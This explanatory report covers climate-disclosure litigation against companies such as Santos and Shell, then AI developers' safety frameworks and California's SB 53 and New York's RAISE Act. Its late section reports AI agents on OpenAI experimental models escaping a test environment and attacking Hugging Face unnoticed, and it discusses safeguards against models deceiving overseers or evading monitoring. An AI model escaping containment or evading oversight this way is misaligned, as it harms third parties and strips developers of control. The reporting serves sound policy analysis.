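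The largest item was hydrogen, which Santos counted on for 2.5 million tonnes a year. Santos planned to sell customers hydrogen in place of natural gas, which would lower their emissions and earn Santos carbon credits to set against its own. No scheme yet gave suppliers credits for selling hydrogen. The figure also assumed that Santos's hydrogen would replace 30 percent, by volume, of the gas in Australia's east coast domestic market. Santos had first considered 10 percent, then raised this to 50 percent after a meeting in September 2020. The 30 percent figure first appears in its records on the day before the investor presentation. Both sides agreed that existing pipelines could carry a blend of at most 20 percent hydrogen.

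Another 1.5 million tonnes came from expanding carbon storage. Luo explained that this figure was whatever was still needed to reach the 2040 target. In court, Santos named three possible storage projects: one offshore at Bayu-Undan, one off Western Australia, and one that would store other companies' CO2 at its Moomba site. A presentation to the board in May 2020 had described the third as too expensive to be viable.

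Hydrogen and expanded carbon storage together accounted for 4.0 of the 5.9 million tonnes. ACCR said that after 2030 the plan relied entirely on credits, with no further cuts in Santos's own emissions.

### Why the court accepted them

The judge first had to decide how shareholders would understand what Santos had said. Santos said its audience knew the industry well, but she rejected that, noting that the company had 127,809 shareholders. ACCR calculated that about four in five of them held fewer than 5,000 shares. The judge did not assume that shareholders had scientific training, but she found that they would know long-term plans change and would expect Santos to adapt its own.

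That finding weakened most of ACCR's case. If shareholders understood the roadmap as describing what Santos could do with the technology, markets and regulation it hoped for, Santos only needed grounds for thinking that each part was possible. The judge thought "realistic" suggests that a plan can succeed, not that it will. Santos had also disclosed some of the difficulties. Gallagher told investors that hydrogen infrastructure would cost trillions of dollars and that nobody had yet worked out how to transport hydrogen on a large scale.

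The judge found that Santos had studied the hydrogen market, commissioned an engineering study and started looking at pipelines. The government supported hydrogen and had created credits for renewable electricity, so Santos could reasonably expect something similar for hydrogen by 2040. She found enough early work on each carbon storage project to justify including it, although little had happened on the one off Western Australia. She also took into account that Santos moved Bayu-Undan to detailed engineering design in 2022. She considered whether each project could contribute, but in this part of her reasons she did not work out whether the three would add up to 1.5 million tonnes.

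ACCR relied on evidence from Santos's own expert on corporate strategy, David Collis, that companies normally spend at least four or five months on a major strategy review and base it on well-documented, quantified analysis. Gallagher had proposed the 2040 date in September 2020, and Santos announced it about ten weeks later. The judge responded that the plan built on several years of earlier work. She also relied on Collis's evidence that a long-term target necessarily depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

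The "clean energy" claim failed because she read the annual report as calling gas cleaner than coal and diesel, not free of emissions. A Santos director had written in comments on a draft of the climate report that he took "clean" to mean totally free of CO2 emissions. She gave his comment little weight because the draft was not in evidence and he was at the meeting where the board approved the final version.

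The judge's reasoning on hydrogen is harder to accept. She found that shareholders would take "zero-emissions" to mean no net emissions, with credits offsetting whatever CO2 escaped. Yet the engineering study estimated that a large plant would release about 600,000 tonnes of CO2 a year after carbon capture, and an expert witness for Santos had written that such hydrogen was "low emissions, not zero emissions". She answered that the industry had no settled meaning for the term and that Santos's reports mentioned offsets. But some of those reports were climate reports from earlier years, and she had accepted that a shareholder might have read only one of the three documents in the case.

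The ruling also makes distant targets easier to defend. Santos modelled the cost of carbon credits for its 2030 target but not for 2040, and the judge accepted that the 2040 projects were not advanced enough to model. It would be unreasonable to demand a precise budget for 2040, but Santos could have let shareholders judge the plan for themselves by telling them that its largest part depended on credits that did not yet exist, and that another part was simply sized to cover whatever the other parts did not.

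ACCR accepted the finding that Santos had done nothing wrong, but said the ruling places "an enormous burden on investors" to work out what companies mean. Monash Lens' *Santos greenwashing case* also criticises the decision and predicts that courts will demand more from such claims over time. Riona Moodley, a climate litigation expert quoted in Darnell's (2026) *Federal Court ruling in Santos case is 'not carte blanche for greenwashing'*, says companies still can't overstate their climate credentials. The court ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs. When the judge published her reasons on 23 February, ACCR said it would study them before considering its options, and it had not announced an appeal.

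### Penalties for false claims about present investments

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had more success in three cases about investment funds. Two were against Mercer and Active Super, which managed pension savings, and the third was against Vanguard, which sold a bond fund.

| Company | What it told investors | What was true | Penalty |
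|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | Its "Sustainable Plus" options excluded companies involved in carbon-intensive fossil fuels, alcohol production or gambling | The options included 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol producers and 19 gambling companies | A$11.3 million (2024) |
| Vanguard | It screened an "ethically conscious" bond fund against ethical criteria | About 74 percent of the fund, by value, had not gone through the screening | A$12.9 million (2024) |
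| Active Super | It had ruled out gambling, coal mining, oil tar sands and, later, Russian investments | It still held such investments, some directly and some through other funds | A$10.5 million (2025) |

ASIC could compare a fund's published exclusions with a list of its holdings. It did not need to show what anyone in 2020 could reasonably have expected about hydrogen in 2040. Active Super argued that its exclusions did not cover shares it held indirectly through pooled funds, but the court held that ordinary investors would not make that distinction.

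The same approach could work against an industrial company that makes specific claims about the present. If a cement maker says it has set aside $500 million for carbon capture, a regulator can check its budget. The regulator has much less to check if the company says only that it has "a pathway" to net zero.

### Suing the directors

A shareholder can also argue that a company's directors are managing climate risk badly, even if every public statement is true. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that owned 27 Shell shares, made this argument against Shell's eleven directors in the High Court of England and Wales in 2023.

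Directors owe their duties to the company, not to individual shareholders, so ClientEarth had to bring a derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any compensation goes to the company. The Companies Act 2006 requires the court's permission for such a claim, because otherwise anyone with a few shares could take control of a company's litigation. The shareholder must first show from the written evidence that there is a case for granting permission.

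ClientEarth relied mainly on two duties. Directors must act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to make the company succeed for its shareholders, taking into account the company's effect on the environment. They must also use reasonable care, skill and diligence. ClientEarth argued that Shell's strategy gave the company no reasonable prospect of meeting its net-zero target and would leave it with assets that lost value as the world stopped using oil. It also said the directors were not complying properly with the 2021 Dutch order, which was then still in force.

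Mr Justice Trower refused ClientEarth permission in May 2023 and again after a hearing in July. He held that the law leaves directors to weigh climate risk against other business considerations. ClientEarth had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith or that no reasonable director could have chosen their approach. Its main evidence came from one of its own lawyers, who was not an independent expert, and there was no agreed method for deciding how a company like Shell should reach net zero.

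ClientEarth wanted the court to order the directors to adopt a strategy for managing climate risk in accordance with their duties, but the judge also considered this order too vague to enforce. He gave weight to the large majority of shareholders who had voted for Shell's strategy. ClientEarth said that investors with far more shares than it held supported the claim, but he inferred from its tiny holding that it was pursuing its own policy aims rather than the interests of shareholders as a whole. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2023.

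A shareholder with a large stake and independent expert evidence would have a better chance, particularly if the directors had ignored a specific warning about a loss to the company. But directors can defend setting a weak climate target, or even abandoning a target, by saying that doing more would have cost shareholders money.

### When a broken target becomes a legal wrong

Suppose a steelmaker tells shareholders in 2026 that it has "a funded plan" to halve its emissions by 2035. The money is for a furnace that runs on hydrogen, and the company warns that the plan depends on the price of hydrogen. If hydrogen stays expensive and emissions hardly fall, the shareholders probably have no claim, because the company had grounds for its target and warned them about the risk that came true.

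The outcome changes if the company's engineers had told the board before the announcement that the furnace could not be ready until 2040. The target then had no reasonable basis, even if the directors hoped the engineers were wrong. If the board had already decided not to build the furnace, the company lied about what it intended at the time. If the company had set aside no money, "funded" was also false, and warnings about the future would not protect that claim under American law.

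The company could also become liable later if it cancels the furnace in 2029 but repeats the target in its next annual report, because it would be making a new statement without reasonable grounds. A company that drops a target can usually avoid this liability by telling its investors. If the furnace company had said in 2026 only that it hoped to explore ways of cutting emissions, shareholders would have had almost nothing to sue over.

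Australia is phasing in mandatory climate reporting, so more companies now have to publish climate information. Shareholders might bring class actions if they can link poor disclosure to a change in the share price, according to Barry Nilsson's *Santos clears the air*. But it adds that companies may face modified liability for certain statements in their sustainability reports during the first three years.

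Anyone who sues has to find out what the company knew. The evidence that a target was baseless is usually in internal emails and spreadsheets, which outsiders rarely see before they go to court. ACCR obtained these from Santos, questioned the people who wrote them, and still lost after four and a half years.

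## What the lawsuits changed in company behaviour

Since 2015, claimants have filed 434 strategic climate cases against companies, more than 50 of them in 2025, according to Setzer and Higham's *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (2026), a yearly count by the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics. A case is strategic if the claimant wants to win and also to influence public debate or other companies. The most common complaint against companies is that they misled people about their climate record or plans, and claimants have won more than 65 percent of such cases with a recorded outcome. They have had far less success in cases meant to directly change what a company emits or make it pay for climate damage.

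| What the claimants allege or want | Cases, 2015–2025 | Filed in 2025 | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading climate claims, by companies or governments | At least 226 | 31 | Claimants won over 65% of those with a recorded outcome |
| A change in a company's overall emissions policy | At least 25 | 1 | No lasting win |
| Damages for contributing to global climate change | At least 43 | 6 | No win |

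These results do not include the June 2026 ruling that TotalEnergies must complete its vigilance plan.

The count relies mainly on a database at Columbia Law School, which includes complaints to regulators as well as lawsuits. Climate change has to be a material issue in the case, so a suit that stops a coal mine because of noise doesn't count, even if it prevents a lot of CO2 emissions. Coverage also varies by country. China's Supreme People's Court says that Chinese courts are handling more than 500 cases related to the country's carbon goals, but the database lists four.

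Setzer and Higham explain in the annexes to *Global trends in climate change litigation* (2026) that the success rate can count a procedural win as a favourable outcome. In July 2025, for example, Italy's highest court allowed a claim against the oil company ENI to go to trial, but ENI has not had to cut any emissions as a result. Claimants also choose which companies to sue, so the 65 percent figure doesn't mean that two thirds of companies' climate claims are misleading. Counts of court cases leave out companies that quietly deleted a claim after a lawyer's letter.

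### Shell's emissions under the order

The order that Shell cut its emissions by 45 percent, in force from May 2021 to November 2024, is the only real test so far of how a company behaves under a reduction order. The Hague Court of Appeal recorded Shell's emissions for most of that period, in millions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

| Year | Scopes 1 and 2 | Customers burning fuel Shell produced | Customers burning fuel Shell resold | Total, including other scope 3 |
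|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83 | 593 | 681 | 1,628 |
| 2019 | 80 | 564 | 708 | 1,631 |
| 2020 | 71 | 452 | 602 | 1,376 |
| 2021 | 68 | 380 | 630 | 1,367 |
| 2022 | 58 | 332 | 578 | 1,232 |
| 2023 | 57 | 319 | 559 | 1,204 |

Shell's total emissions fell by 427 million tonnes between 2019 and 2023, but 255 million of that came in 2020, before the court ruled, when the pandemic reduced demand for fuel. Between 2021 and 2023 they fell by another 163 million tonnes, or 12 percent. They have changed little since, and Nasralla (2026), in *Shell's emissions broadly stable at around 1.1 billion tons CO2 equivalent*, reports that they were largely stable in 2025.

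Shell's oil output fell by 20 percent between 2019 and 2023, from 1.82 to 1.45 million barrels a day, and its gas output fell by 28 percent. Some of this fall came from selling oil and gas fields, which keep producing under their new owners. In 2021, for example, Shell sold its fields in the Permian Basin in Texas to ConocoPhillips for $9.5 billion. These produced the equivalent of about 175,000 barrels a day, a fifth of the total fall in Shell's oil and gas output over those four years. Shell also left its Russian projects after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a decision unrelated to the Dutch court case.

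Sales of oil and gas fields can't explain the fall in emissions from fuel that Shell bought and resold. That fall accounts for 71 of the 163 million tonnes. But Shell's customers may have bought the same fuel from other suppliers. Between 2016 and 2023, the energy in the oil products and gas that Shell sold fell by 29 percent, and the emissions from burning the fuel it sold fell by 32 percent, so nearly all of the fall in emissions came from selling less fuel rather than cleaner energy. According to a summary of the *Shell PLC 2025 Annual Report and Accounts*, the carbon intensity of Shell's energy products was only 9 percent lower in 2025 than in 2016. Shell's target for 2030 is a cut of 15 to 20 percent.

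The reductions in Shell's own operations are more likely to be real, at least in part. By 2025 its scope 1 and 2 emissions were 36 percent below their 2016 level. Shell also ended routine flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at oil wells, which prevents emissions instead of passing them to another company. But the published totals don't show how much of this reduction came from measures like this and how much from selling fields and refineries.

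### Did the order cause any of this?

The timing of one target is the best evidence that the order changed Shell's plans. In June 2021 Shell's chief executive, Ben van Beurden, wrote that the company would appeal but would also speed up its strategy. That October Shell set its target of halving scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030. The claimants may have helped bring about this target, which was later the reason their claim on scope 1 and 2 emissions failed.

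While the order was in force, Shell still dropped its plan to reduce oil production and loosened its intensity targets. This did not immediately defy the court, because the order set no interim targets or penalty and its deadline was still years away.

Shell's output has so far not risen since the appeal court lifted the order, though it should have if the order had been holding back production. Shell produced the equivalent of 2.80 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, compared with 2.84 million in 2024. Enerdata's *Shell's oil and gas production declined by 1% in 2025* breaks this down into a 3 percent rise in oil and other liquids and a 5 percent fall in gas. One year is too short to tell whether the order limited production, because a new field takes years to develop.

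A comparison with BP also suggests that the order against Shell had a limited effect. In 2020 BP planned to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. It lowered this target to 25 percent in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025. No court had ordered BP to cut anything, yet it retreated at about the same time as Shell and went further. Comparing two companies can't prove much, but the order probably influenced Shell's target for its own operations and had little effect on how much oil and gas it planned to sell.

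### Why Shell moved to London

Shell announced in November 2021, less than six months after the judgment, that it would move its headquarters and tax residence from The Hague to London. It said it wanted to replace its two classes of shares with one, which would simplify the company and let it buy back shares faster. Dividends on one of the two classes were subject to a 15 percent Dutch tax.

Given the timing, the judgment may have contributed to Shell's move, but Shell's explanation is plausible. Unilever, which also had a Dutch and a British parent company, had moved to a single British one a year earlier without any climate order against it. Moving also did not free Shell from the order, which stayed in force for almost three more years. The move may be more useful in later cases, where Shell can argue that Dutch courts no longer have jurisdiction.

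### Cases that stopped projects

Lawsuits over permits have had more visible effects than lawsuits over targets. In the Finch case, the UK Supreme Court held in 2024 that before approving an oil project, a planning authority had to assess the emissions from burning the oil. Drilling stopped at the Surrey site, and the developer has not yet submitted a revised assessment. Setzer and Higham also count the abandonment of a coal mine in West Cumbria by its developers among the ruling's effects.

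But a permit case can embarrass a company without stopping its project. Brazilian prosecutors and campaigners challenged the state oil company Petrobras over exploration near the mouth of the Amazon, partly because nobody had assessed the climate effects. Petrobras began drilling in October 2025, and no court has halted it. Even when a case succeeds, other producers may supply the fuel instead, and the ruling doesn't set how fast the company must reduce the rest of its emissions.

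### What happened to share prices

A lawsuit can cost shareholders money before a court orders anything. *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow and Higham, 2024) found that a company's shares returned 0.41 percent less than expected, on average, after someone filed a climate case against it or a court ruled against it. The study covered 108 lawsuits between 2005 and 2021 against companies listed in the United States and Europe, according to Sustainable Investor's *Climate Litigation Decreases Firm Value*.

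The researchers used an event study, a standard method in finance. Altiorem's *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* explains that this method compares a share's actual return with the return expected from its usual relationship to the market. Suppose an oil company's shares normally move in line with the market. If the market falls by 1 percent around the day of a ruling and its shares fall by 2.5 percent, the researchers would attribute the extra 1.5 percentage points to the ruling.

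The effects were largest for the Carbon Majors, mainly the world's biggest fossil fuel producers. Their returns were 0.57 percent lower after a filing and 1.50 percent lower after an unfavourable decision. For a company worth $200 billion, these losses would be about $1.1 billion and $3 billion. TotalEnergies, by comparison, had to pay €39,000 when it lost its French advertising case. Markets also reacted more strongly to cases that used new legal arguments or came from new jurisdictions.

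Sato and colleagues conclude that financial markets treat climate litigation as a relevant risk, but their results don't show that companies changed their behaviour. A loss of 1.5 percent is easy to miss among an oil company's ordinary price movements, and an event study can't show whether the price later recovered. It also doesn't establish why investors sold. They might have expected damages, learned something new about the company's exposure to climate policy, or disliked the publicity. The sample ends in 2021, before the best-known advertising rulings and before Shell won its appeal. If investors react more strongly to novel cases, later cases of the same kind may have had smaller effects.

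Setzer and Higham's review of later research gives some support to the idea that investors take climate litigation into account. A 2025 study by Voeten found that victories in cases against governments over their climate policies raised the share prices of renewable energy companies and lowered those of coal companies, which suggests that investors expect such rulings to affect which businesses make money. In a 2026 survey by Gostlow and colleagues, equity investors called climate litigation financially material but disagreed about when and how it matters. Their answers may not match how they trade.

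### Do lawsuits make companies promise less?

Some companies respond to the risk of greenwashing claims by saying less about the climate, which is known as greenhushing. In 2025 a Brazilian consumer group, IDEC, asked the airline GOL for information about a scheme that let passengers offset their flights. GOL ended the scheme and deleted the publicity for it. IDEC sued anyway, seeking at least 5 million reais (about $1 million) in damages. In Australia, the gas company Woodside put less emphasis on the Paris temperature goals after Greenpeace sued it, and Greenpeace later settled.

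Canada is the clearest example of a legal change that made companies promise less. In June 2024 it began requiring companies to have adequate evidence for environmental claims about their business. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, promptly removed almost everything from its website. In April 2025 Royal Bank of Canada dropped its goal of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance. The bank cited the new law and said its method might not have measured some of this finance properly.

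Many of the other retreats had less to do with liability. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050. The six largest American banks left around the time Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the alliance closed in October 2025. Republican officials had accused such alliances of breaking competition law by acting together against fossil fuel companies. In February 2025, Wells Fargo, one of the banks that left, dropped its 2050 target for the emissions it finances. It said that many of the conditions the target depended on, such as public policy and new technology, had not come about.

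Political opponents of climate action in the United States also use the courts, so companies can face legal trouble for having climate goals as well as for missing them. Setzer and Higham estimate that about 12 percent of climate cases filed in 2025 aimed to obstruct climate action, and find the pattern clearest in the United States. A bank that fears both kinds of lawsuit has a strong reason to say little about its climate goals.

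For oil companies, profits probably matter more than either. High oil and gas prices after the invasion of Ukraine made fossil fuels very profitable, and both Shell and BP scaled back their plans to reduce production. When falling oil prices later reduced Shell's revenue, its chief executive, Wael Sawan, promised to cut spending and speed up oil and gas production, according to S&P Global's *Shell promises spending cuts, oil and gas growth to tackle price weakness* (2026). High prices alone therefore can't explain the retreat, and Shell has apparently decided that oil and gas offer investors better returns than the alternatives whether prices are high or low.

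Litigation seems to have changed what companies say more than what they plan to produce. Companies that faced claims or new legislation, such as GOL and the Canadian oil producers, changed their wording, while BP gave up its production cut without having lost a case over it. (Some AI developers have likewise loosened their safety frameworks without losing in court.) Most of the world's largest companies still have a net-zero target, so there has been no general collapse in climate pledges. But counting these targets can miss a good deal of weakening, because a company that lowers its 2030 target and keeps its 2050 one is still included. Targets that companies keep to themselves are even harder to track because they leave little public evidence.

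Claimants are now filing fewer new cases about misleading claims. Setzer and Higham suggest that claimants may be wary of driving companies into silence about their climate efforts ("greenhushing"), that companies may have become more careful, or that companies may have learned from earlier rulings how to make honest claims. If companies have become more careful, the lawsuits have worked as intended, even though the result looks much like greenhushing from the outside.

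### What is lost when a pledge disappears?

Campaigners can reply that losing an empty pledge does little harm. If an airline has no plan to reach net zero, it will emit just as much after it deletes the promise, and its customers will no longer be misled. Royal Bank of Canada's goal was worth dropping because the bank itself doubted whether it had measured its progress correctly.

The reply is less convincing when a company has a serious plan that might fail. A steelmaker building a hydrogen furnace can't be sure it will meet its target, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. If it stays silent, investors can't compare it with competitors that have no plan, and its managers can abandon the furnace without explaining why. Courts can reduce this harm by accepting honest uncertainty, as the Australian court did when it dismissed the case against Santos. That ruling may not last, because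 the shareholder group ACCR has appealed.

A company that publishes less is also harder to sue, even if its emissions are the same, because claimants lose evidence such as the targets and emissions reports that judges used against Shell and TotalEnergies. But it can't erase what it has already said, and Setzer and Higham point out that deleting a claim may itself become evidence that the company knew the claim was wrong.

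## Statutes that bind AI developers to their published safety frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. So a developer there can no longer get rid of its framework by deleting it, as an oil company usually can with a voluntary climate target. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's AI Act goes further than either. But developers still write most of the content of their frameworks, so what these laws can enforce depends on what the frameworks contain.

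### What the frameworks contain

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have since published one. GovAI, a research organisation, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these voluntary documents became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

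In most frameworks, the developer picks a few capabilities that could cause severe harm and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models and applies extra safeguards to any that cross a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two thresholds: "High" for models that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" for models that could create new ways. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

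Suppose a new model can find and exploit security flaws in well-defended computer networks without human help. OpenAI would class it as High in cybersecurity. Before release, the model would need safeguards against misuse, such as blocking dangerous requests, and enough security to prevent its theft. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

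Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure. Its thresholds are the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. An internal Launch Review forum approves each model release, according to Google (2026).

Some promises in these documents are much easier to enforce than others. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind must not release a model widely until an internal body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. A regulator could check this by asking for the safety case and the date of approval. But Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties only "where required or appropriate", so it could involve nobody and say that it hadn't considered outside involvement appropriate.

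Even the firmer promise commits Google only to following a procedure, because its own staff decide whether the safety case is good enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the current version, praises the framework's stricter security standard but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

OpenAI may also "adjust" some of its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Under the conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause resembles Shell's promise to move "in step with society", but OpenAI's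 conditions are more specific, so an outsider has more to check.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This commitment was about as firm as a promise in a framework can be. An outsider with access to the company could have checked whether the safeguards existed and whether development had continued without them.

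On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it treats as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also publishes regular Risk Reports, some of which outside experts review. An appendix says that, broadly, Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model if it had a clear lead over other developers, but not if they were about to build something similar.

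Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company does have to publish more than before. It dropped the pause because, it argued, if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

This is the substitution argument that Shell made in court. Both sides in that case could cite estimates of how much oil other producers would replace. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI models, so it is hard to say how much a pause by one developer would improve safety. The argument is probably stronger when several companies are only months apart than when one is well ahead, which is roughly the distinction Anthropic drew.

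Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in four and a half months. Most revisions are much smaller than February's, but anyone who wants to hold a developer to its framework first has to establish which version applied on the day in question.

### What SB 53 requires

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California became the first US state with a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025.

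The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the law's findings, smaller companies' models may also pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and the state may then need further legislation.

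A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

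A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing such risks. It must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include:

- how it sets thresholds and tests whether a model has reached them
- which safeguards it applies as a result
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages the risks of using its models internally

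A developer that wrote nothing about outside assessors would break the law, but one that wrote that it rarely used them would apparently comply, because the statute does not prescribe how developers use them. California's legislators earlier considered requiring third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some models, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but the final law requires neither.

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and large developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption, so a developer that sincerely misread its own framework could still have broken the law.

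Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework whenever it likes, without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change, though the statute doesn't require the reasons to be good. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause by publishing the new text with its reasons. The 30-day period also means that a developer might weaken its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have failed under the old version, and publish the change four weeks later. A court might refuse to accept that an unpublished framework had replaced the published one, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

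Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. For the smallest company the duties cover, with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The statute does not define how to count violations. Releasing one model without the promised safeguards could count as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as a separate violation each day, with a maximum of $30 million after 30 days.

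Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A campaign group, a competitor or a customer can complain to the Attorney General but can't sue the developer under SB 53. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a danger or a violation, and they can sue an employer that retaliates. This protection may be important because much of the evidence that a developer broke its framework will be inside the company, as it was in the Santos case.

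### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, and that it was doing so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

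OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report. The company also told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the law.

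OpenAI may be right about what it intended, since extra protection against a model acting on its own makes most sense when the model can do so for a long time. But the company gave this explanation in the safety report for the model in dispute. If the explanation only clarified the framework, OpenAI did nothing wrong by putting it there, but if it added a new condition, it was a material change, and SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification. A court would have to decide from the text which it was, and the statute has no rule that ambiguous wording counts against the developer that wrote it. German advertising law is stricter on companies, since Katjes had to explain its ambiguous term in the advertisement itself.

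OpenAI's answer also depends on tests that it designed and ran itself. A judge would have to rely on those tests to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and experts still disagree about how to measure autonomy. By contrast, auditors will be able to check Shell's emissions in 2030.

Punishing OpenAI for this also carries a risk. The company classed the model as High without being sure it was. If a cautious classification brings extra duties and possible fines, the next developer with an unclear test result has a reason to choose the lower class.

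The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. It had apparently announced no action over the allegation by early December 2026. The Midas Project had no right to bring the case itself.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing serious risks, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had written a separate compliance document for SB 53 in December 2025. If the legal duty applies only to the document a developer writes for the regulator, the developer can keep its more ambitious promises in another document, where breaking them would not violate the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to those promises, but only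 if they were false or misleading when the developer made them.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI tools. The attack included more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. It lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

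SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but defines them narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A serious break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside both definitions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake.

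OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

Whether OpenAI complied with its framework is a separate question from the gap in the reporting rules. A framework must cover the risks of using models internally, and a developer that promised to contain its experimental models and didn't may have broken that promise even if nobody was hurt. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena at the end of that month while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative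 Subpoena* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, but the caption of the complaint cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

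Bonta's choice of laws is understandable, because he wants a court order against risky testing and SB 53 has no provision for ordering a developer to stop doing something. It offers penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If he prefers the general laws even for the best-known loss of control so far, SB 53 may be more useful as a source of evidence than as a basis for lawsuits.

### New York's RAISE Act

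Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law but differs from it in a few important ways, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment defines large developers by their revenue, where the original act used computing power.

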